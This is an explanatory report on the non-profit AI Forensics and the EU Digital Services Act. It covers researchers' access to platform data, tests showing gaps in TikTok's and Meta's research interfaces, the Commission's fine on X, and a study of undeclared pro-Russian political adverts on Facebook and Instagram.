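# AI Forensics and the EU Digital Services Act: data access, systemic risk and enforcement

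## What is AI Forensics, and what does the Digital Services Act let it do?

AI Forensics is a European non-profit that investigates the algorithms and advertising systems of large online platforms such as TikTok, Facebook and X. Its researchers collect their own data, usually without the platform's cooperation, and publish what they find. The law they rely on most is the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation that sets duties for online services, with the strictest duties for the largest. The largest services must disclose some of their data and examine the harm they may cause. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate and fine them.

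### Origins and funding

AI Forensics grew out of Tracking Exposed, a project that the privacy activist Claudio Agosti started in 2016 with help from Italian hacktivists. Agosti and Marc Faddoul, who had begun his career designing algorithms, founded the group in 2021, according to its *About Us* page. It took over Tracking Exposed's work when that project closed in 2023. Faddoul directs the group from Paris.

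Two experiences from the Tracking Exposed years still shape how AI Forensics works. *Tracking Exposed Evolution* (Agosti, 2023) describes comparing the recommendations YouTube reported through its official interface with those that appeared on screen. Only a small share matched. It also describes two years of inconclusive legal action against two platforms. By the time Agosti's team had documented a violation for a court, the platform had changed and a new violation had replaced it. Agosti gives this as one reason AI Forensics does not sue. It publishes quickly instead, so it depends on regulators to force a platform to change.

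The team had 17 members in the first half of 2025, according to AI Forensics' *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for that period. Foundations pay for most of the work. In 2023 grants supplied 82% of the budget and contracts 18%. The Open Society Foundations, Luminate and the Limelight Foundation filled a gap after the largest funder changed its model, according to AI Forensics' *Annual Report 2023*. The budget grew by nearly half in 2024. AI Forensics' *Annual Report 2024* lists the Omidyar Network and Civitates among the newer funders, along with income from a share in two Commission contracts for technical help with enforcing the DSA. The Commission is therefore a client of AI Forensics as well as the authority that assesses its evidence. This is a reason for caution when the group describes its own influence, but not for dismissing its studies, whose methods it publishes.

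### Four ways of gathering evidence

AI Forensics draws its data from four main sources:

Ad repositories are public, searchable archives of adverts that the DSA requires very large platforms to keep. Scraping means collecting data automatically from a platform's public pages without using its official interface. Researchers create and operate test accounts, also called sock puppets, to see what an algorithm serves to a user who behaves in a given way. In data donation, users give researchers a copy of their own platform history.

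Test accounts come closest to a laboratory experiment, because the researcher controls where the simulated user is and what it does. In 2023 AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, another non-profit, used a similar technique on Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, then called Bing Chat. They used automated browsers to ask it election questions from several locations in Switzerland and Germany, and a third of the answers contained factual errors. However, a test account's feed may differ from anything a real user sees. Data donation provides real users' histories, but only from volunteers, and Agosti recalls that the number of people willing to install his browser extension limited what the project could study.

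AI Forensics sometimes uses official interfaces, but in its report for 2023 it argues that they leave out the data needed to study recommendations, and that data taken directly from the screen is more trustworthy. The YouTube comparison supports the claim about trustworthiness, but only for one platform at one time.

### What the largest platforms must do

The DSA dates from 19 October 2022, and EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists it as in force. One section sets special duties for the largest services. Under Article 33, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, these duties apply to services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, and that the Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of its designation.

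Under Article 34, a designated company must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. It must do so at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Article lists four groups:

The Digital Services Act lists four categories of systemic risk. The first is the spread of illegal content. The second is negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child. The third is negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security. The fourth is negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

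These terms are loosely defined. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, a scholarly article, points out that Articles 34 and 35 do not mention disinformation. It appears only in the recitals, the explanatory preamble, yet experts on the Act now broadly agree that it is a key systemic risk. In the article's account, companies, regulators, auditors, academics and non-profits compete to define "systemic risk", and the companies start with the most data and discretion. Measuring risks independently is one way to influence the definition, because a company can more easily leave a risk out of its assessment if nobody else has measured it.

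Article 35 also requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has identified, and suggests many, from changing the recommender system to marking deepfakes. One harmful video or fraudulent advert does not prove a breach, because the company must mitigate risk, not remove every harmful item. A researcher has to show that the measures as a whole fall short, which usually takes quantitative evidence.

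Under Article 37, each company must also pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance, which ends in an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company must publish the report and its risk assessment, but it may remove confidential passages. Outsiders therefore see the assessments late and sometimes with parts missing.

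Article 39 requires the ad repository to give each advert's content, advertiser and payer, dates, main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. The entry must stay up for a year after the advert last ran. But when a company takes an advert down as illegal or against its rules, the repository must no longer include the content or the names of the advertiser and payer, so anyone studying scam adverts would benefit from copying them before the platform removes them.

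Article 40 covers access to data for researchers, with one procedure for public data and another for non-public data.

Only the Commission can enforce the duties in this section of the Act. Other rules apply more widely, such as the ban on targeting adverts using sensitive data like religion or sexual orientation, which the European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* overview lists among users' rights. The authorities of the country where a very large platform has its main EU establishment can also enforce those rules, unless the Commission has opened a case on the same infringement.

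### How a Commission case proceeds

A case often starts with a request for information. The Commission can send one before opening proceedings, and can also question the company's auditors. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover. A request does not establish that the company has done anything wrong, or that a case will follow.

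The Commission may open formal proceedings under Article 66 when it suspects an infringement. National authorities must then give the Commission any information they hold on the matter, and they can no longer act on it themselves. Opening proceedings establishes only that the Commission has a suspicion. The Act sets no deadline for the next step, so a company can remain under investigation for years without any finding against it.

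If the investigation supports the suspicion, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and the remedies it is considering. The company has at least 14 days to reply and a right to see the Commission's file, and the Commission may base its final decision only on objections the company had a chance to answer. Preliminary findings are more significant than the opening of an investigation because the Commission has examined evidence and reached a view, but the company may still persuade it to drop some or all of the findings.

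X and AI Forensics have opposite complaints about access to the file. *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules* (Brandstätter and Hirst, 2026) reports X's argument that tight limits on reading and quoting documents undermined its defence. Faddoul of AI Forensics told Ströbele Romero, in an interview for the German news site netzpolitik.org titled *We can have retaliation against us*, that the file on X contained the names of his group, and that the US Department of Justice obtained the file from X and leaked it unredacted.

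A company may offer commitments at any point in the proceedings. The Commission can make them binding and end the case without finding that the company broke the law. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information. If the Commission finds no breach, it closes the investigation by a decision. Otherwise it adopts a non-compliance decision, which orders the company to fix the breach. If the company acted intentionally or negligently, the Commission may also fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year. Only a non-compliance decision establishes a breach, and the company can challenge it in the EU courts. The Commission adopted its first non-compliance decision in December 2025, fining X €120 million. EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that works on disinformation, lists the grounds as deceptive design, a deficient ad repository and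 obstacles to data access for researchers.

### How outside evidence reaches the regulators

In the simplest case, AI Forensics publishes a report and takes it to officials. In 2023, for example, it worked with the Finnish firm CheckFirst on a study of search results and recommendations in Amazon's French and Belgian bookshops, covering some 60,000 books. It presented the results to the Commission's digital policy department and to Arcom, the French media regulator. The Commission can investigate on its own initiative, so it can use such a study, but the Act does not oblige it to respond. "We only know it's been received," Faddoul told Ströbele Romero about the cases where his group has supplied evidence. EU DisinfoLab also describes unclear expectations and inconsistent feedback, but it does so in a notice for a talk by Faddoul, so it is hardly an independent source.

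Unlike the other routes, a complaint obliges an authority to assess a particular matter. Under Article 53, users of a service, and organisations with a mandate to act for them, can complain to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA in each member state. The coordinator "shall assess the complaint" and, where appropriate, pass it to the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base. Both sides have the right to be heard and to be told about the complaint's progress, in accordance with national law.

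The coordinator has to assess the complaint but does not have to open an investigation. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on risk assessments, ad repositories and data access. If a complaint concerns one of these rules, Article 65 allows but does not require the coordinator to send the Commission a reasoned request to look into the matter, setting out the facts. The Commission may then decide not to open a case.

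AI Forensics can also try to shape the rules before they take effect. In 2023 it commented on the Commission's draft rules for researchers' data access and, jointly with AlgorithmWatch, on the draft rules for audits. According to AI Forensics' report for that year, the Commission cited the Copilot study in its draft guidelines on protecting elections. This is good evidence that officials knew of the study, but much weaker evidence that it changed what they wrote.

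AI Forensics has a more regular role in the Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments that platforms and other organisations sign. It joined in 2023 and belongs to the subgroups on generative AI, on monitoring and reporting, and on crisis response, where it sits on the elections steering committee. All signatories belong to a task-force chaired by the Commission. The task-force decides by consensus, so any signatory, whether a platform or one of its critics, can hold up a decision.

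In February 2025 the code became the first official code of conduct under the DSA. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) notice confirms that it is still voluntary, but the yearly audits under Article 37 must now cover very large platforms' commitments under it. Digital Watch lists services of Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, but not X, among those that report on their commitments every six months.

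AI Forensics also files reports, and uses them to criticise fellow signatories. Its report for the first half of 2025 discusses TikTok's labels on posts about the Polish presidential election at length. AI Forensics found that in the five days before the second round, 57% of the election posts it was monitoring had no label, and that users outside Poland could not see the labels at all. If signatories systematically fail to keep to a code, Article 45 lets the Commission and the board of national coordinators do no more than "invite" them to take action.

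The Commission orders some of the evidence it receives. One of the two contracts from 2024, under the consultancy Visionary Analytics, covers evidence gathering and compliance monitoring. The other, under the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, covers prominent and recurring risks in the member states. Faddoul says that regulators also make specific requests outside any contract, and that his group sometimes does this work unpaid. In all these cases the regulator chose the subject, so the work is evidence of demand for the group's skills, but little evidence of whether the group's own investigations lead the Commission to act.

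## What platform data does AI Forensics want, and can researchers get it?

AI Forensics wants the individual posts and adverts that platforms show their users, with details such as dates and view counts. It also wants non-profits to get this data on the same terms as universities, and it wants to be free to scrape platforms so that it can check the data they provide. Article 40 of the DSA entitles researchers to much of this, but many have struggled to get any data, and those who succeeded have found large gaps in it.

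### The two routes under Article 40

Article 40(12) covers data publicly accessible on a platform's website or app. Researchers request it from the platform, which must provide it without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. This route has applied since 2023. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), a guide from the Commission's research service, list the conditions. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep personal data secure. They may request only the data they need to study systemic risks in the EU. They do not need a university post, so AI Forensics can apply.

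Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as a company's internal data on the risks it has identified and its measures against them. To get this data, applicants must also belong to a research institution as defined in EU copyright law and promise to publish their results free of charge. Staff of a non-profit can apply only if their organisation meets that definition or they work with someone whose institution does.

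Researchers send these applications to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The coordinator in the country of the platform's EU base makes the decision. Within 80 working days it must either send the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the researcher why it will not, though it can extend the deadline if it explains the delay. The request sets out how the researcher will get the data, for example by direct transfer or inside a secure system that the data never leaves. The platform can ask for changes, for instance because it does not hold the data. Commercial sensitivity may justify tighter security, but not an automatic refusal.

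The detailed rules for non-public data are in a delegated act, a law the Commission makes under powers from the main Act. It came into force on 29 October 2025, and researchers have been able to apply since. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By then, any application from the opening weeks had passed the 80-day mark. The Commission mentions no completed request, so nearly all the evidence on how Article 40 works in practice concerns public data.

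### The test of TikTok's Research API

TikTok opened its Research API to Europe in July 2023. This programming interface supplies data to approved researchers, and only academics can use it. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, tested how complete the API's data was. Entrena-Serrano works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and the other three authors work at AI Forensics.

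The team started from donated viewing histories, which held links to about 260,000 videos. The API is supposed to supply metadata for each link, such as who posted the video and how many people watched it. It returned nothing for 70,239 links, with no error code to explain why. The creators might have deleted these videos or made them private, or the API might have left out videos that anyone could still watch. The team scraped TikTok's public pages to tell these cases apart. About 36% of the missing videos were no longer public, but almost all the others still were.

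Part of the problem was how the API handled requests. The team had asked for videos in batches of 100, the maximum. If a batch included a video that was no longer public, the API sometimes left out public ones too. New batches recovered around 12,000 videos. The team then began requesting each of the remaining 32,000 or so individually, on two consecutive days. TikTok allows only 1,000 requests a day, so the whole list would have taken about 64 days.

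| Outcome for the 70,239 videos | Share of the 70,239 | Approximate number | Share of all 260,000 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| API returned data on a later attempt | 18% | 12,400 | 4.8% |
| No longer public | 36% | 25,300 | 9.7% |
| Public, but missing from the API | 46% | 32,300 | 12.4% |

The study's headline, that one video in eight was missing, comes from the bottom row. The report gives the share as 12.46%, presumably from unrounded numbers.

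The team stopped on 16 May 2025 to write its report. By then, it had confirmed through one-by-one requests that 18,961 videos were still missing, or 7.3% of the original links. These requests had recovered only a few hundred videos, so most of those not yet checked individually were probably missing too.

A more serious qualification is that the headline figure includes videos that TikTok openly excludes. Its documentation states that the API leaves out videos from Canada, from creators under 18 and from the previous 48 hours. Canadian videos and adverts, in roughly equal numbers, make up a little over half of the 46%, but TikTok's list of exclusions does not cover adverts. The team found no reason for the rest, which make up 21% of the 70,239, although some may be by minors. Without the Canadian videos, about one video in 11 was public but missing without a documented reason. That figure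 is the better guide to how much TikTok leaves out without disclosing it, although the one-in-eight figure better reflects how far a researcher can rely on the API.

The missing material included almost 10,000 adverts and 32 of TikTok's own videos. One of those videos, its chief executive's response to the US bill to ban the app, had more than 30 million views. Another 163 accounts each had at least five videos in the sample, with no data for any of them. Ninety of these accounts listed Canada as their region. Several of the other 73 also belonged to Canadians, so the team could not work out how TikTok decides where an account is.

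In a second experiment, which did not depend on donors, the team spent a week in May 2025 collecting the first 100 videos that TikTok's German feed showed each day to a logged-out visitor. It then picked ten older posts at random from each creator and looked for them in the API. After the team excluded Canadian accounts, 339 creators remained. The API returned all ten posts for 69.3% of them and none for five accounts (1.5%), including The Sun, a British newspaper with 30 million followers. Because five accounts is so few, the true share could easily be half or twice as large, and creators who reach the top of one country's feed are not typical of TikTok.

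Entrena-Serrano and his co-authors say they draw no legal conclusions and make no accusations against TikTok, but their closing pages call on the Commission to make TikTok comply with Article 40. They sent TikTok's API team examples and an advance copy of the report. TikTok agreed to a meeting but had given no public explanation when the report came out. The researchers also set up a public dashboard that checks ten of the missing videos every day. Most stayed unavailable throughout the first month.

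### An independent test

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) of the University of St. Gallen tested the same complaint with their own data, although they knew of the earlier study and cite it. They ran a test account on Instagram before the US election of November 2024 and another on TikTok before the German election of February 2025. Both accounts interacted mainly with political content. They recorded more than 4,000 posts in total as the platforms delivered them. Between March and June 2025, they searched for the same posts in TikTok's Research API and Meta's equivalent, the Meta Content Library. They found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

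The TikTok result includes posts that had vanished from TikTok altogether, which may be why it looks worse than one in eight. Only 77% of the posts were still online on 4 March 2025, so deletions could account for nearly all of the gap. The AI Forensics study gives a similar result if deleted videos are counted, since 22% of the donated links never returned any data. The two studies therefore show similar overall losses for researchers, but Bekavac and Mayer's work does not confirm that TikTok's API leaves out one public video in eight.

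Bekavac and Mayer argue that deleted posts also matter, because platforms are most likely to remove the harmful ones. In their sample, 54% of political posts were still online at the last check, compared with 79% of other posts. Some of the posts that disappeared already had more than a million views.

The Instagram gap had a different cause. For much of the study period, Meta gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts in the sample. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 in November 2025. The 100-follower threshold would exclude only about 2.5% of the same posts, so much of this gap may have closed. Stories and live streams remain unavailable because they disappear before they enter the library.

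Meta's research interface omits much of the information about the posts it provides. Instagram sent 236 data fields to the browser for a single post, and the interface offered 100 of them. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record fact-checks, content warnings or limits on a post's reach. If so, researchers lack data on what Meta did about a harmful post, and Article 35 legally requires such measures.

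### What AI Forensics asks for

AI Forensics set out its demands jointly with Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit that monitors online political debate, in *Unpacking TikTok's Data Access Illusion* (Alvarado Rincón, Denkovski and colleagues, 2025). The article, published on the same day as the TikTok study, draws on DRI's attempt to study the February 2025 German election with the Virtual Compute Environment, the tool that TikTok offers to civil society.

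This tool works in two stages. In the first, researchers can view up to 5,000 records a day, only from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and cannot download them. In the second, they submit a script containing their whole analysis to TikTok, which reviews it, runs it on the full set of public data and returns totals but no individual records. DRI used the tool in January and February 2025 and received no results files. TikTok later appeared to have revoked DRI's login without giving a reason.

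The two groups mainly want individual records. With totals alone, researchers cannot combine TikTok's data with other sources, follow up a pattern they did not expect, or notice that something is missing. AI Forensics could count the videos missing from the Research API only because it had a list of specific videos to look for. The groups also want TikTok to give civil society the same access as academics, since Article 40(12) does not distinguish between them, and to release data without first reviewing each analysis. However, the TikTok study shows that access to the Research API would not solve the whole problem.

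That is why AI Forensics also wants legal protection for scraping. Without scraping, the team could not have told a deleted video from one that the API had left out. Gaps are even harder to detect when a researcher asks the API for every video with a certain hashtag, because there is no list to compare the results with. Checking whether the official data is complete requires independently collected data. A regulator could collect it too, and the study suggests that the Commission consider scraping in-house.

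Scraping carries legal risks. Platforms commonly forbid it in their terms of service, and X has sued researchers over it. Researchers who accept a platform's terms to get official access may face greater liability if they also scrape.

### The platforms' privacy argument

TikTok's main defence is data protection. When the Commission criticised its research tools in October 2025, TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards could bring the DSA into conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It asked regulators to explain how to reconcile the two, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Meta denied any breach and said it had already changed its data access tools. X rejected applicants from outside the EU on data protection grounds.

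This argument has some merit, because a public post is still personal data, and people who delete a post may not expect a researcher to keep a copy. Both TikTok and Meta require researchers to delete material that is no longer available. This protects users, but it also removes the posts that Bekavac and Mayer consider most important. Researchers can use the Virtual Compute Environment to analyse videos by minors, which the Research API excludes, without seeing any child's individual records.

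The critics' best reply is that TikTok is inconsistent. It already gives academics individual records through its API, and both academics and non-profits must show how they will protect personal data. It is hard to see why records that are safe with a university would be unsafe with a non-profit that has met the same conditions. X's position was even weaker, because it sold equivalent access to anyone for $5,000 a month. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, argue that privacy should determine how researchers get public data, not whether they get it. They accept that choosing safeguards remains hard when a study would be impossible with anonymised data.

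### What the Commission has done

The Commission has accepted several of these arguments, but so far it has fined only X. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that for five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for applications and approved none. By May 2024 it had rejected about 95% of applications, and it told the Commission that three employees assessed them part-time.

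In its decision on X, the Commission held that a platform cannot refuse researchers public data only because they have no institutional affiliation or work outside the EU, and cannot charge them for it. The decision binds only X, but its reasoning makes TikTok's practice of reserving its API for academics look hard to defend. The case did not settle whether researchers should get individual records or only totals, because X already gave individual posts to the researchers it accepted.

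In its decision, the Commission says that a contract banning researchers from independently scraping public data is "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". Researchers who meet the conditions do not need the platform's permission first, since waiting for it could cause the "undue delay" that the Article forbids. They still have to protect the data they collect, and if X blocks them, they have to show that they qualify.

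X then had to propose remedies. Under its action plan, X will screen applications faster, provide data free of charge and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. In an opinion of 15 June 2026, the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, called the proposed changes partially adequate but found X's plans for auditing them, and therefore the action plan as a whole, insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan in July after clarifying several points that X must take into account, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

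Bekavac and Palmieri point out that the plan deals mostly with who gets access and barely covers how complete the data must be. X promises "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and the DSA does not define "publicly accessible". X has agreed only to drop a contractual ban on scraping, so it could still block scrapers by technical means. Bekavac and Palmieri want the audit to compare X's research data with what users see on screen, as their own study did for TikTok and Instagram. An audit that checked only whether X had set up an application form and waived its fees could miss the kind of gap that AI Forensics found at TikTok.

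It is unclear whether the X decision cites AI Forensics. MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* reports that the Commission has published the 181-page text. Marsh and Seiling write that the Commission drew on exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, names a study by a French institute that found only 58% of a sample of adverts in X's ad repository. Neither analysis mentions AI Forensics. Faddoul may well be right that the case file contained his group's name, but a case file holds far more than the decision cites.

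The cases closest to AI Forensics' research are less advanced. On 24 October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. It objected to burdensome procedures and tools that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). AI Forensics had published a closely matching complaint four months earlier. This is weak evidence that its study influenced the finding, because the Commission had been investigating TikTok's data access since February 2024 and many other researchers had raised similar problems.

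More than a year later, both data cases still appear to be open. In December 2025 the Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising, while its investigation into data access continued. On 30 November 2026 it made commitments from Meta legally binding, but these cover only how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

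## Did its studies prompt the Commission's cases against Meta and TikTok?

AI Forensics may have helped prompt the Commission's 2024 case on Meta's advertising, but the public evidence does not show that it did. The group published a study of political adverts on Facebook and Instagram on 17 April 2024, and the Commission opened proceedings against Meta on the same subject 13 days later. Several other groups had already documented the same network of adverts, and the Commission cited public reports in its stated reasons without naming any. The Commission opened its TikTok case in February 2024, so the group's 2025 studies of TikTok came too late to prompt it.

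### How many political adverts Meta caught

*No Embargo In Sight* (Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin, 2024) measured how often Meta detected political adverts that advertisers had not declared. At the time, Meta had stricter rules for political adverts than for others. Advertisers had to prove their identity, live in the country where the advert ran and show a "paid for by" label. But Meta relied on them to declare that an advert was political, so anyone could avoid the rules by leaving a box unticked.

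The team took the 30 million adverts launched in 16 EU countries in January and February 2024 from Meta's ad repository, which has covered all adverts aimed at people in the EU since August 2023. They labelled more than 3,000 adverts in 14 languages by hand and used them to train a language model to identify political adverts. They followed Meta's definition, which covers politicians, parties, elections and "social issues" such as immigration and the economy. On adverts held back from training, the model scored 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many political adverts it finds with how often its flags are right. The model used only the text, so it could miss a political cartoon above a neutral sentence.

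The team estimated that advertisers had not declared 66% of political adverts, and that Meta had caught fewer than 5% of those. Roughly six in ten political adverts therefore ran without the required label. Meta did best in Ireland, the only English-speaking country in the study, where it caught 22.8% of undeclared political adverts, compared with 3.9% in Hungary.

The 5% figure is sensitive to mistakes by the model, because political adverts are rare. Bouchaud told CNRS News that about 98% of the 30 million adverts were commercial (*Russian propaganda floods Europe's social networks*, 2024). If the model had wrongly flagged just 1% of those, it would have added nearly 300,000 false cases to about 600,000 real ones, and almost all of them would have looked like political adverts that Meta had missed. The researchers used their hand-labelled adverts to correct the model's scores, according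 to AI Forensics' press release, *Pro-Russian propaganda operation exploits Meta failures on political advertising* (2024). This should have reduced the problem, but the estimate still changed. *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024), the later conference paper, puts the share that Meta caught at 7.7%. That is a better figure to quote than "under 5%", although it still means that Meta missed more than nine in ten.

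A simpler check supports the same conclusion. The dataset held 293 undeclared political adverts that named the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and Meta had caught 16.3% of them. Adverts about a political figure clearly fall under Meta's definition, and a basic keyword search would have found these.

The study's other main result is that 60% of the undeclared adverts that Meta did treat as political were not political under Meta's own rules. The team labelled 100 such adverts from each country by hand, giving Meta the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases. It also labelled 100 adverts per country that advertisers had declared as political, and judged that fewer than half met the definition. Either Meta and many advertisers misapply the rules, or the team read them more narrowly than Meta and its advertisers do. The 60% figure is therefore less certain than the finding that Meta missed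 most undeclared political adverts.

### The pro-Russian network

The team then looked for coordinated campaigns among the undeclared adverts. It linked any two adverts whose texts were copies, rewordings or translations of each other, a method adapted from Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. Large clusters of linked adverts from different pages suggested a single operator.

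One cluster promoted investment scams. Another spread pro-Russian messages in France and Germany and closely resembled Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for cloning newspaper websites. This network's adverts often responded to the news. In November 2023, for example, after Germany's governing parties agreed to double military aid to Ukraine, it ran 463 adverts in Germany criticising the government and its support for Ukraine. Meta treated fewer than 20% of the network's adverts as political, usually after many people had seen them.

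AI Forensics counted 3,826 pages in this network. In one place the report gives this as the number of adverts, but its summary and the press release refer to pages. The numbers of pages and adverts may be close, since many pages ran a single advert before the operators abandoned them.

The group has also described the network's reach inconsistently. Its project page, AI Forensics' *No Embargo In Sight* (2024), says that the campaign reached over 38 million users in France, Germany, Italy and Poland. The report, the press release and Bouchaud's own website all give the same number for France and Germany alone. The report's daily averages of 138,590 accounts in France and 37,326 in Germany add up to about 40 million over 228 days, so the project page is wrong. The error probably arose because Italy and Poland appeared in a follow-up study in May.

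The team reached 38 million by adding up the number of accounts that Meta reports saw each advert, so someone who saw ten adverts counts ten times. Who Targets Me's *Disinformation ads, Systemic Risks and the Digital Services Act* (2024) offers an independent check. The group studies political advertising through a browser extension that records the adverts its users see. Between 1.3% and 1.8% of its 3,849 German users had seen the campaign, depending on which list of pages the group used. The same share of Germany's 45 million Facebook accounts would be 580,000 to 800,000.

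Who Targets Me thought this hard to reconcile with AI Forensics' total, because it assumed that about 24 million of the 38 million were in Germany. The daily averages imply only about 8.5 million. Users who had seen the campaign saw three or four of its adverts on average, so 8.5 million would mean two to three million German accounts. The remaining gap is easier to explain, because the extension works only for Facebook on a computer and its users tend to be young and left-leaning, whereas the adverts mostly targeted people over 50. A reasonable estimate is that the campaign reached up to one in 15 German Facebook accounts in eight months.

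It is debatable whether that is a systemic risk. Who Targets Me found that the campaign's adverts were at least 15 times rarer than those of Greenpeace Germany or the European Parliament, and doubted that they had changed German opinion on the war much. But Article 35 concerns the quality of a company's precautions as well as the harm done. Meta had known about this operation since 2022 and still approved thousands of its adverts, which is strong evidence that its precautions were poor.

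### The 13 days before the Commission's case

The report of 17 April called for the Commission to start proceedings against Meta under Article 35. The Commission did so on 30 April, citing concerns about deceptive adverts, disinformation campaigns and coordinated fake accounts. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of protecting Europeans from "targeted disinformation and manipulation by third countries", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram*.

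AI Forensics has made stronger claims about its own role over time. Its follow-up in May 2024 only listed the two events in order. In June, Bouchaud told CNRS News, "I informed the European Commission", which then announced the proceedings. By April 2025 the group claimed, without offering new evidence, that the severity of its findings had "motivated" the Commission to open the case. Faddoul told netzpolitik.org that the group knows only that its evidence has been received, which is a more cautious claim and easier to defend.

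According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notice, the Commission based its decision to open the case on the risk assessment that Meta submitted in September 2023, Meta's answers to formal requests for information, publicly available reports and the Commission's own analysis. AI Forensics' study could be among the public reports. But the Commission was probably preparing the case before the study appeared, because it is unlikely to have analysed the risk assessment, questioned Meta and studied its answers in the 13 days between the study's publication and the opening of the case.

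The Commission also had plenty of other reports to draw on. Bouchaud and colleagues list them:

| Who reported | When | What they documented |
|---|---|---|
| EU DisinfoLab | September 2022 | Doppelgänger, including 80 adverts |
| Meta | 2022 | The operation's links to two Russian companies |
| Viginum | June 2023 | The use of cloned websites and Facebook adverts |
| CheckFirst | June 2023 | A large investment scam using cloned news sites |
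| Reset | October 2023 | Hundreds of thousands of mostly dormant pages and about 300 political adverts |
| DFRLab, a US research group | February and March 2024 | 563 adverts |

AI Forensics' main contribution was scale. Earlier investigators had mostly searched for suspicious adverts by hand, whereas its automated method found about seven times as many pages as DFRLab had found adverts. It also estimated Meta's overall failure rate, which is more useful for a case about systemic risk than a collection of examples. The study may therefore have strengthened the Commission's case or brought the announcement forward. The timing fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if the Commission wanted to act before the European elections in June.

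### What AI Forensics found next

The network kept running after the case opened. AI Forensics and CheckFirst found another 275 undeclared pro-Russian adverts between 1 and 27 May 2024, with a combined reach of 3.1 million accounts, again counting some people more than once. Italy and Poland were new targets, and Italy accounted for nearly half of that reach. The operators had begun to put dots and spaces inside words such as "Ukraine", presumably to get past Meta's filters.

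This follow-up, AI Forensics' *Pro-Russian Ads Campaigns Approved by Meta* (2024), describes a notable increase in reach in recent weeks. But average daily reach was lower than in the first study, by more than three quarters in France and more than half in Germany. The follow-up covered only adverts matching certain keywords and missed some that Meta had removed, so the fall may not be real. Even so, the two studies together do not show that the campaign was growing in its original markets.

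In *Influence by Design*, Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025) compared AI Forensics' archive of more than 8,000 Doppelgänger adverts with leaked internal files from the Social Design Agency, one of the Russian companies behind the operation. They matched 76 of the agency's cartoons to 360 adverts on Meta. These matches are better evidence than the earlier studies had, because they tie adverts directly to the company. The earlier studies had identified the network mainly by its resemblance to known campaigns.

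The EU had sanctioned the agency in July 2023. Bouchaud and colleagues used screenshots of the agency's advertising accounts to estimate that Meta had earned at least $338,000 from the agency's adverts in the EU after that date. They extrapolated this figure from a sample of costs, but any payment from a sanctioned company raises a legal question that the DSA does not cover.

The leak also contains some evidence in Meta's favour. Notes from a meeting at the agency in June 2024, two months after the study and the opening of the case, record that political advertising had become impossible in Germany, though "loopholes" remained in France, Italy and Poland. Bouchaud and colleagues know of no such ban by Meta, but the operators evidently found it harder to advertise in Germany, for reasons not given in the notes.

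Meta has said publicly that it was fighting the operation effectively. In August 2023 it called Doppelgänger "the largest and most aggressively persistent covert influence operation from Russia", but said it had little impact on the platform. In early 2024 Meta reported that its defences were forcing the operators to use cruder methods. Of the five adverts it presented as examples, it had blocked four automatically before anyone saw them and the fifth within hours. The leaked notes on Germany partly support Meta's account. But Meta chose the five examples, so they are weak evidence about the adverts it approved.

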